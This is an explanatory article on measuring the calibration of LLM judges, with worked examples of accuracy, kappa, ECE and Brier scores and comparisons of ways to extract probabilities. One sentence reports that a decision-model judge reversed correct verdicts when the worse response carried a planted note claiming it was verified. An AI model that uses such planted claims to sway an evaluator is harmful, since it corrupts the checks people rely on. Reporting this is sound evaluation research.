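# Calibration measurement for LLM-based evaluators and thresholds for accepting them

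## Automated evaluators, their verdicts and what calibration means

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates the output of another model. The term covers the model, its prompt and its settings, because changing any of them can change the results. Developers use judges to grade answers in benchmarks, to check whether a document supports a claim, and to supply rewards in training. Many judges return a pass or fail verdict on each item, and some attach a probability to it. Calibration is the match between these stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the items it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out positive. The two common measures of calibration are the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Teams also set an acceptance threshold, which is the value of some metric that a judge must reach before they use its verdicts.

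*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using LLMs as judges to evaluate chatbots, and reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. The main attraction of LLM judges, also called autograders, is their low cost. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, found that a judge with a single well-written rubric in several cases matched or beat non-expert human graders using less than a thousandth of the time and money.

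An evaluator's prompt contains the item to evaluate, a rubric (the written criteria for a good answer), and usually the question or task that produced the item. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats: a score for a single response, a choice between two responses, and a score relative to a reference answer. A cut-off turns a score into a pass or a fail, and many rubrics require a binary answer from the start, such as whether a reply gives the correct refund period.

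What comes out varies more. In the experiments of Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the LLM judges returned a verdict and an explanation, with no probability. The "decision models" in the same experiments, which work more like classifiers, returned a probability for each permitted answer and no text. (Getting a usable probability out of an ordinary LLM judge takes some extra method, and the choice of method matters.)

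### Checking verdicts against human labels

LLM judges often make mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three of them on two sets of binary criteria, one for students' chemistry answers and one for chatbot replies to health questions, and the judges matched the human labels between 70% and 80% of the time. Dev and colleagues list known biases, including a judge's preference for its own output and sensitivity to the order of the options. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, therefore advises evaluators to validate judge outputs against human judgements on a representative sample.

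The items in such a sample form the validation set, and the label treated as correct for each item is its reference label. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research-integrity norms, is a typical case. Three people labelled 1,000 model responses, and the majority label served as the reference. One judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with the reference on 90.8% of the 997 responses with a valid judgement. Pairs of human annotators agreed with each other on 90.5% to 93.2% of responses.

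This example uses a fictional validation set of 100 items, small enough to work through by hand. The judge gives each item a pass probability, which is its estimate of how likely the item is to deserve a pass. Its verdict is "pass" whenever that probability exceeds 0.5.

| Pass probability | Items | True passes by reference label | Observed pass rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 0.00 | fail |
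| 0.25 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | fail |
| 0.55 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | pass |
| 0.75 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | pass |
| 0.95 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | pass |
| All | 100 | 54 | 0.54 | 70 passes, 30 fails |

The share of items whose reference label is pass, here 0.54, is the base rate. Setting verdicts against reference labels gives a 2 by 2 table:

| | Verdict: pass | Verdict: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: pass | 50 true passes | 4 false fails | 54 |
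| Reference label: fail | 20 false passes | 26 true fails | 46 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference label:

accuracy = (true passes + true fails) / all items = (50 + 26) / 100 = 0.76

Sensitivity is the share of truly passing items that the judge passes, and specificity the share of truly failing items that it fails:

sensitivity = true passes / (true passes + false fails) = 50 / 54 = 0.926

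specificity = true fails / (true fails + false passes) = 26 / 46 = 0.565

So the fictional judge is lenient. It almost never rejects good work, and it lets through 20 of the 46 items that should fail.

Some agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the judge's accuracy, 0.76. Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each passed items at its own overall rate without looking at them. Here 54% of the human labels and 70% of the judge's verdicts are passes, so chance agreement is 0.54 × 0.70 + 0.46 × 0.30 = 0.516. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.50, which is halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

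*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example of why the correction matters. If only 10% of items are positive, a judge that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 0.90 but a kappa of zero. Kappa has critics too, partly because it changes with the base rate. Like accuracy, it also stays the same if the counts of false passes and false fails are swapped, so a judge that passes bad work can get the same scores on both metrics as one that fails good work.

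*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested a cheap decision model and a frontier LLM on 495 human-labelled claims, asking each model whether a document supported each claim. Their balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity, averaged here over 11 data sets) was 73.3% and 73.8% respectively, a gap well within sampling error. However, the cheap model approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims and the frontier model 14.1%, giving specificities of 0.77 and 0.86. For a component meant to stop unsupported claims, specificity is the more relevant measure.

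Many real judges may also answer "cannot assess", an option the fictional table leaves out. Those items can be dropped, counted as fails or kept as a third category. Rao and Callison-Burch show in their paper on agreement metrics that the estimated quantity depends on this choice. In their audit of 24 papers on LLM judges, they found that authors almost never report the choice as deliberate.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

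None of the figures so far uses the probabilities, except to decide which side of 0.5 an item falls on. Calibration does use them. A judge's pass probabilities are calibrated if, for every value p that it returns,

P(reference label is pass, given pass probability p) = p

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, illustrates calibration with ten items that each receive a probability of 0.7. If seven turn out positive, the probabilities are perfectly calibrated on that set. Calibration is a property of groups because a single item is either positive or negative, and neither outcome can confirm or refute a probability of 0.7.

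The fictional judge does poorly by this standard. Its 40 items at 0.95 should contain 38 passes but contain only 34, and its 20 items at 0.75 should contain 15 but contain only 12. At 0.25 the judge underestimates the passes, with 2.5 expected and 4 in the labels. Across all 100 items, the expected number of passes is 62, but the labels contain 54. ECE and the Brier score each condense discrepancies like these into one number, though with groups of 10 or 20 items some of the discrepancy may be due to chance.

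A third property, separate from accuracy and calibration, is ranking ability, meaning whether passing items tend to receive higher probabilities than failing ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen passing item has a higher probability than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The fictional judge scores 0.85.

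The three come apart easily. On the same 100 items:

- A judge that returns 0.54 for everything is perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy is only 0.54 and it ranks nothing.
- A judge that returns 0.6 for every passing item and 0.4 for every failing one has perfect accuracy and is badly calibrated, since all of its 0.6 items pass.
- A judge that returns 0.02 for every passing item and 0.01 for every failing one ranks perfectly. It is miscalibrated, and with a cut at 0.5 it fails everything, for an accuracy of 0.46.

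A judge that can't rank items can be highly accurate only when most items in the sample deserve the same verdict. If 95 of 100 items deserve a pass, a judge that returns 0.99 for all of them is 95% accurate, even though its scores don't separate good items from bad ones.

An extreme real case of ranking without calibration comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model stated its chance of resolving each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis and then attempted them. It was forecasting its own success rather than judging someone else's work, but the arithmetic is the same. The stated probabilities averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found only 9. Its ranking was still a decent guide to which problems to try first. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 3 of the 8 problems that it had placed between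 0.80 and 0.89, compared with 2 of the 42 between 0.50 and 0.59.

More accurate models are not necessarily better calibrated either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared models fine-tuned for judging with the same models before fine-tuning, and found that their calibration was similar although their accuracy differed.

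Poor calibration is usually the easier of the two failures to repair. With enough labelled items, someone can learn that this judge's 0.95 should be 0.85 and correct it. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small classifier that checks answers against a reference, and its probabilities became almost perfectly calibrated after a rescaling with a single parameter. This kind of correction can't help the judge that returns 0.54 for everything, because every item would still have the same score afterward.

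Even specialists confuse calibration with separation. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) describes two LLM judges of search results as well calibrated because most of the relevant results scored 0.5 or more and most of the irrelevant ones 0.4 or less. This is evidence that the judges separate relevant results from irrelevant ones. But a judge that gave 0.5 to every relevant result and 0.4 to every irrelevant one would also fit the description, and its probabilities would be badly wrong.

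### Whether the item passes, or whether the verdict is right

A judge's score of 0.9 is ambiguous. It may be a pass probability, which in *BERT-as-a-Judge* is the probability that the answer under review is correct. Or it may be a verdict confidence, the probability that the judge's own verdict is right. Radharapu and colleagues estimate verdict confidence by training a small add-on model to predict from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is correct. For an item that deserves to fail, a good judge's pass probability is near 0 while its verdict confidence is near 1, so confusing the two can make a good judge look very bad.

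With a cut at 0.5, the conversion from one to the other is simple. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, takes the larger of p and 1 − p, so that a pass probability of 0.05 becomes a "fail" with confidence 0.95. Applied to the fictional judge, this merges five groups into three:

| Verdict confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 |
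| 0.55 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |

The judge is overconfident because its average confidence, 0.85, exceeds its accuracy, 0.76. The top row combines the 20 fails at 0.05, all of them correct, with the 40 passes at 0.95, of which 34 were correct. A table of verdict confidence therefore cannot show that the judge's confident fails deserve more trust than its confident passes.

Calibrated pass probabilities guarantee calibrated verdict confidence, but the reverse is not true. Suppose a judge issues equal numbers of passes and fails, all with confidence 0.8, and is right on 90% of the passes and 70% of the fails. It is right 80% of the time overall, so its confidence is calibrated, but its pass probabilities are wrong. Items it gives a pass probability of 0.8 actually pass 90% of the time, and items it gives 0.2 actually pass 30% of the time.

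The same distinction applies to ranking. The paper by do Rosario and Atef separates how well a probability sorts claims into supported and unsupported from how well the corresponding confidence sorts the model's right verdicts from its wrong ones. The second was weaker for their decision model. The fictional judge also has a lower AUROC for sorting its own verdicts (0.75) than for sorting items (0.85). Which one matters depends on the use. A team that sends doubtful verdicts to a human reviewer needs the second, which a high value on the first does not guarantee.

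### Other things people mean by calibrating a judge

"Calibrating" an LLM judge often means bringing its outputs into line with human opinion, and much of the literature on it has nothing to do with probabilities. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) presents AutoCalibrate, a method that drafts and revises the scoring criteria in the judge's prompt so that its scores correlate as closely as possible with expert labels. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also uses the word this way, recommending that teams calibrate LLM judges with human experts so that their grades diverge little. A judge can meet this standard without producing a probability. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) treats alignment with human ratings and probabilistic calibration as separate improvements.

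In another usage, calibration means correcting a pass rate. The fictional judge passes 70% of items where people pass 54%, so anyone who reports its raw pass rate as the quality of the tested system overstates that quality by 16 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, undo the bias with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected pass rate = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

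For the fictional judge this is (0.70 + 0.565 − 1) / (0.926 + 0.565 − 1) = 0.54. This matches the human rate exactly only because sensitivity and specificity come from the same 100 items. In real use they come from a separate human-labelled sample, which Lee and colleagues call the "calibration dataset". *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also lists this formula under "calibration methods", along with prediction-powered inference, which adjusts a judge's average score by its average error on human-labelled items.

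Context does not always show which sense of calibration an author means. NAAIMES, for example, tells evaluators to check "the bias and calibration of the grader", and any of the three senses would fit. The sense affects what a team can do with the judge afterwards. Correcting the fictional judge's pass rate from 0.70 to 0.54 fixes the overall rate but does not change the probability assigned to each item, so only 85% of items marked 0.95 pass.

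## Where a judge's probabilities come from

The fictional judge came with pass probabilities, but a team using a real LLM judge has to extract them. The team can ask the judge for a number, read the probabilities of its verdict tokens, run it repeatedly and count votes, or train a small model (a probe) on its internal activations. It can also replace the judge with a decision model. These methods measure different things, so the same judge can have quite different probabilities for the same item.

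Most experiments that compare the methods use pairwise judging, where the judge picks the better of two responses, A and B. The probability that A is better then replaces the pass probability.

### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a number in the prompt. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had each judge return its choice, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and an explanation. The score is a verdict confidence. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, asked for a winner and the probability that A was better, which is the pairwise version of a pass probability. Both versions take one call and work with any model that returns text.

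When a judge rates its confidence on a numeric scale, the calibration figures depend on how the ratings are converted to probabilities. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, collected ratings from 1 to 10 and converted each rating c to (c − 1)/9, which turns a 9 into 0.89 and a 5 into 0.44. Dividing by 10 would have given 0.90 and 0.50, and neither conversion is obviously right.

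Stated numbers also tend to bunch near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers also clustered at high values. When they trained one of the models with a reward for calibration, its ECE (the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency) fell, but its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones did not improve. Training had mostly shifted the stated confidence among a few common values. The trained model's success rate dropped by 39.1% from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, while its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%. These models were solving problems rather than judging, but a judge that answers 0.95 almost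 regardless of the item has the same defect.

### Reading token probabilities

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. With two permitted verdicts the formula is

P(pass) = e^(l_pass) / (e^(l_pass) + e^(l_fail))

where l_pass and l_fail are the logits of the two verdict tokens. Only the difference between them matters. Equal logits give 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. The fictional judge's 0.95 corresponds to a difference of about 2.9.

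In practice, a team makes the judge answer with a single token, reads the probabilities of the permitted tokens at that position, and rescales them to sum to 1. If "pass" has probability 0.90, "fail" has 0.05, and other tokens make up the rest, the rescaled pass probability is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) = 0.947. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues did not rescale, but they added up the probabilities of spelling variants, such as "yes" and "Yes", among the 20 most likely tokens.

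*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applied the method to five judges that returned only "A" or "B", using both answer orders and three versions of the rubric. Swapping the order changes which response "A" refers to, so the probabilities have to be converted to refer to the same response before anyone compares or averages them.

The method's weakness is that it measures how likely the judge is to write a word, not how likely the verdict is to be right. The problem is probably worst for judges that reason before answering, because the next word is usually settled by the end of the reasoning. Radharapu and colleagues tested seven such judges on difficult pairs. A confidence score based on token probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.64.

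Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its token probabilities. For commercial models, access depends on the provider. Tian and colleagues report token-probability results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but none for OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that the providers withheld the probabilities for those three, but the same table also omits three open-weight models, so there may be another reason. Because access may differ even among OpenAI's models, a team should check the documentation for the exact model it plans to use.

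### Counting votes over repeated runs

A third option is to run the same prompt several times with random sampling and use the share of runs that return "pass" as the pass probability.

A vote share over ten runs can take only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and verdict confidence can take only six, from 0.5 to 1. The fictional judge's 0.95 would need at least 20 runs. Vote shares are also noisy. If a judge would pass an item 75% of the time in the long run, its vote share over ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.14.

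More runs reduce both problems, but the compute required grows in proportion. Because a vote share measures how repeatable a verdict is, more runs don't help when the judge misreads the rubric the same way every time. All the runs then agree on the same wrong verdict.

### Training a probe on hidden states

A probe reads the judge's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally before producing its output. Radharapu and colleagues use a linear probe as an add-on model to estimate verdict confidence. They ran each judge on items with known answers, recorded its hidden states at the last token, and trained the probe to minimise the squared error of its predictions. Hidden states from the middle layers worked best. Once trained, the probe needs only one run of the judge per item.

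The method needs access to hidden states, which rules out judges that a team can reach only through a text interface. It also needs many labelled verdicts. The data set that supplied the training items has about 23,000 comparisons, far more than most teams have in their validation sets. A team that retrains the judge may have to retrain the probe too.

### Decision models

A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer, so there is no need to extract one, but unlike an ordinary judge, it cannot generate an explanation of its verdict.

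A judge's probabilities come from training. Kev-4B, an open decision model in Subramanian's study, adds a small set of trained weights and a new output layer to an existing four-billion-parameter language model. Subramanian also tested the language model without these additions, reading its token probabilities for the same options. Its ECE was 0.204, compared with 0.058 for Kev-4B. The test pools differed in size (1,538 and 4,864 judgements), so the improvement is only approximate.

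A probability that a model returns directly can still be poorly calibrated or unstable. Across the 14 decision models in the study, ECE ranged from 0.019 to 0.132. Repeating the same request to five of them changed the chosen option in at most 4% of cases, but one model's probabilities moved by 0.039 on average and by as much as 0.111. Good calibration on ordinary items is also weak evidence of how a model will handle doctored ones. Jev 1.14 had the lowest ECE, but 23.3% of its correct verdicts were reversed when the worse response had an added note claiming that someone had verified it.

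### Overconfidence on JudgeBench, and a scoring puzzle

*JudgeBench* (2024) is a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is objectively correct and the other is wrong. Tian and colleagues ran 14 models on 350 of these pairs, with stated numbers and with vote shares over ten runs. For eight of the models they also report token probabilities:

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | ECE, vote share | ECE, token probability |
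|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The accuracies are those with stated numbers. Stated numbers had the lowest ECE for six of the eight models. One exception, DeepSeek-R1, reasons at length before it answers, which may make its repeated runs differ in informative ways.

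Mistral-Nemo's score of 20% in the accuracy column is odd. Each item has two options, so a judge that guesses at random should score about 50%, and chance would move that figure by only two or three points on 350 pairs. Taken at face value, the score means that Mistral-Nemo preferred the wrong response four times out of five, and that reversing its verdicts would have made it 80% accurate.

Scoring is the more likely cause. The *JudgeBench* protocol presents each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and counts inconsistent verdicts and ties in both trials as incorrect. Under this rule, a judge that guesses at random scores 25%, because it has to be right twice, and a judge that always picks the first response scores zero. Tian and colleagues do not report whether they followed the rule, or how they scored answers that broke the required format. But Subramanian averaged probabilities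 over the two orders instead of penalising inconsistency, and on the same number of JudgeBench pairs even a decision model with 0.8 billion parameters reached 54%. Format errors may also have contributed, but they are a less natural explanation for the token-probability results, where the softmax always favours one of the two options and Mistral-Nemo still scored only 23%.

A rule like this inflates ECE. A judge that always states a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time in either order is perfectly calibrated. But if its errors in the two orders are independent, it is right in both only 64% of the time, so the rule alone produces an ECE of 0.16. The inflation is largest for weak judges, which tend to be less consistent. In Subramanian's study, swapping the order changed 38.6% of Kev-4B's verdicts on JudgeBench, compared with 1.4% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

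If Tian and colleagues did use the rule, their table exaggerates the difference in calibration between strong and weak judges, but overconfidence would remain. If Mistral-Nemo was overconfident at every level, its accuracy and ECE imply an average stated confidence of about 0.95. Even with an accuracy of 55%, its average confidence would exceed its accuracy by 0.40.

They also tried a remedy: one model reads the verdicts and critiques of several judges and makes the final decision. With Qwen3-235B in that role, ECE fell to 0.064, from 0.118 when the same model judged alone. With GPT-4o, ECE was 0.44, slightly worse than when GPT-4o judged alone.

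### How an easy test set can hide overconfidence

Radharapu and colleagues compared four methods: a stated number, two ways of counting votes over ten runs, and their probe. They trained the probe on one collection of comparisons and then tested everything on two benchmarks that it had not seen, JudgeBench (620 pairs in their version) and the easier RewardBench (about 3,000). These are the ECEs of stated numbers and probes for six of their eight judges, where "J1" marks a model fine-tuned for judging:

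| Judge | JudgeBench, stated | JudgeBench, probe | RewardBench, stated | RewardBench, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.106 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.128 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.263 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.190 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.155 | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.140 |

The probe wins every row on JudgeBench but loses every row on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the judges' higher accuracy on RewardBench, and an example shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge states a probability of 0.95 for every verdict. Its ECE is 0.25 on a hard test where it is right 70% of the time, but only 0.01 on an easy test where it is right 94% of the time, even though it states the same probability throughout. A more cautious method that always returns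 0.80 would win on the hard test, with an ECE of 0.10, and lose on the easy one, with an ECE of 0.14.

A judge that is overconfident at every confidence level cannot have an ECE above its error rate, because no probability can exceed 1. If it is wrong on 3% of the items, its ECE is at most 0.03, even if it is always certain. An underconfident judge's ECE can exceed its error rate on an easy test, so a cautious probe can have a high ECE there.

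A low ECE on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated a judge will be on harder items. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones was within about 2.5 points of that of the judge's stated confidence for six of the seven judges with results, and 5.6 points higher for the seventh. The probe was not much better at identifying errors, and much of its advantage in ECE came from its lower overall confidence.

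### Stated numbers against token probabilities

Two further experiments favour stated numbers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared methods on 490 pairs. One prompt asked for the probability that A was better, and another method read the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". Landesberg grouped the results by probability and compared each group's average with how often A really was the better response:

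| Probability range | Stated: average | Stated: A better | Token: average | Token: A better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The mean error over the five groups was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These means weight the groups equally, whereas ECE weights them by size. Weighting by size would probably make the token probabilities look worse, because most of them fell in the top and bottom groups, where the errors were 0.37 and 0.29. A was better less often when the judge's stated probability was 0.69 than when it was 0.43, though some of the groups may be small.

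Landesberg suggests that asking for a probability forces the judge to deliberate. But the prompt asked for a single number with no explanation, so any deliberation must have been invisible. A simpler explanation is that token probabilities become extreme when a judge has to pick a letter. In another of Landesberg's tests, a judge gave 95% intervals around its own scores, but the intervals were too narrow, and only 74% of them contained the reference score.

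The study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues is closer to pass or fail judging. Seven open-weight models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, classified students' science answers by whether they met a rubric item. The three data sets contained about 22,750 responses. The average ECE was 0.166 for stated confidence, 0.229 for the vote share over five runs and 0.235 for token probability. The lowest ECE for any combination of model and method was 0.100, for the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, with stated confidence.

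The vote shares were poorly calibrated because the models usually repeated the same verdict. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of the items, four agreed on 6.1%, and three on 4.5%. The average vote share was therefore about 0.97, while the verdicts were right roughly 74% of the time. This difference of 0.23 accounts for essentially all of the ECE.

Among the larger models, however, token probabilities were better than stated confidence at separating right verdicts from wrong ones on two of the three data sets, with AUROCs of 0.644 against 0.612 and 0.657 against 0.639. A team with enough labels to correct the token probabilities might reasonably prefer them, but without such labels, stated confidence is the safer choice for models like these.

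### Decision models against generative judges

Subramanian compared the 14 decision models with four generative judges on established benchmarks and measured calibration on the pooled pairwise benchmarks. The four best decision models had ECEs of 0.019 to 0.031. The generative judges, which all stated their probabilities as numbers, had ECEs of 0.038 to 0.087. The table below shows selected ECEs and Brier scores (the mean squared difference between probability and outcome). Lower is better for both.

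| Judge | Type | ECE | Brier score | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | decision model | 0.019 | 0.119 | 4,864 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | decision model | 0.038 | 0.126 | 4,864 |
| Clef | decision model | 0.132 | 0.179 | 4,864 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | generative | 0.038 | 0.068 | 1,538 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | generative | 0.056 | 0.160 | 4,822 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | generative | 0.075 | 0.103 | 4,846 |
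| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | generative | 0.087 | 0.061 | 1,536 |

Subramanian ran the two reasoning judges on only two of the four pairwise benchmarks (last column), so their ECEs come from a different mix of items. Haiku and GPT-5.6 without reasoning judged nearly the same pool as the decision models, so they make a fairer comparison. Jev's ECE is well below theirs.

Opus has the worst ECE of the generative judges but the best Brier score in the study. This is possible because the Brier score also improves when a judge separates the cases well, and Opus was right about 93% of the time on its two benchmarks. With an error rate of about 7%, overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most about 0.07. Opus's ECE was 0.087, so some of its miscalibration must be underconfidence, the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found in most of their judges.

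### The same judge can have several ECEs

A judge's expected calibration error (ECE) can change with the benchmark and with the method used to get its probabilities, even when the underlying model is the same. In the JudgeBench experiment of Tian and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.18 when it stated its probability as a number and 0.35 when the probability came from ten votes. Its accuracy was 64.3% with both methods. J1 Llama 8B had an ECE of 0.263 on one benchmark and 0.007 on another with the same method.

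Results can differ even when the model family, method and benchmark appear to match. Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.474 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model asked to state its confidence on JudgeBench, while Radharapu and colleagues measured 0.145 for another. The two experiments used different prompts and different selections of pairs, and may also have used different model versions and scoring rules.

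An ECE therefore describes a judge, an elicitation method and a test set together. A statement such as "GPT-4o has an ECE of 0.39" leaves out most of what a reader needs to use it, including the wording of the request, the number of runs, the difficulty of the items and the treatment of inconsistent or invalid answers. A team that changes any of these has to measure the ECE again. For instance, if the fictional judge's owners switched to vote shares over ten runs, no item could receive a probability of 0.95, so the group of 40 items at that value would disappear. The ECE would probably change even if every verdict stayed the same.

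## Computing expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated probabilities with reference labels, group by group, and averages the discrepancies. Researchers call these groups bins. The formula is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − p_b|, summed over all bins b

where N is the number of items, n_b is the number in bin b, p_b is the bin's mean stated probability, and o_b is its observed frequency, the share of its items that turned out positive. Because the formula uses absolute values, an overestimate in one bin cannot offset an underestimate in another.

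The computation has four steps:

1. Choose the target: either pass probabilities, checked against the pass labels, or verdict confidence, checked against whether each verdict was right.
2. Sort the items into bins by that probability.
3. Compute each bin's mean probability and observed frequency.
4. Multiply the gap between the two by the bin's share of all items, and add up the results. Empty bins contribute nothing.

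With the fictional judge's pass probabilities as the target and one bin for each value, the calculation looks like this:

| Mean pass probability | Share of items | Observed pass rate | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
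| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.110 |

The judge's probabilities therefore differed from the pass rates of their groups by 11 percentage points on average. Although this is called the "expected" calibration error, it is an estimate from one finite sample, not a true expectation. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) therefore prefer to read the "E" as "estimated" in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*.

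### Pass probabilities or verdict confidence

ECE began as a measure for binary problems. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), the original version binned predictions by the probability of the positive class, and a later version for multiclass problems binned them by the model's confidence in its chosen class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used the confidence version, which is now more common. Both versions apply to a pass/fail judge, and they can give different values.

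Here is the same calculation for the fictional judge's verdict confidence:

| Verdict confidence | Share of items | Share right | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.090 |

ECE has fallen from 0.110 to 0.090, although the verdicts and labels are the same. The whole difference comes from the top bin. At a confidence of 0.95, 19 of its 20 fail verdicts and 38 of its 40 pass verdicts should be right, but all 20 fails and only 34 passes are. When fails and passes are binned separately, the gaps are one verdict and four verdicts, for a total of five. In a shared bin, the underconfidence in the fails offsets part of the overconfidence in the passes, so the gap is three. Nothing cancels at 0.75, because the passes and fails there are both overconfident.

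*V-ECE* (2026) splits the calibration error of a binary model into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. For the fictional judge, these are 0.100 and 0.010. Their sum, 0.110, is the ECE of the pass probabilities, and here their difference, 0.090, is the ECE of the verdict confidence. If the bins above and below 0.5 mirror each other, switching to verdict confidence never raises ECE and can lower it substantially. For the earlier example of a judge that was always 0.8 confident but more accurate on its passes than on its fails, ECE is 0.10 for pass probabilities and zero for verdict confidence.

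A team that plans to average the pass probabilities, or to pass only items above a cut-off such as 0.9, needs the ECE of those probabilities. This includes a team that releases confident passes automatically and has people check the fails. The ECE of verdict confidence measures only whether, for example, verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time when passes and fails are taken together. That is enough for a team that treats both kinds of verdict alike.

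### When a judge gives only verdicts

Some teams that have no probabilities compute ECE by treating a pass as a probability of 1 and a fail as 0. For the fictional judge, this makes two bins. Of the 70 passes, 50 deserved to pass, so the gap is 1 − 0.714 = 0.286 and the contribution is 0.70 × 0.286 = 0.20. Of the 30 fails, 4 deserved to pass, which contributes 0.30 × 0.133 = 0.04. The ECE is 0.24, which equals the judge's error rate.

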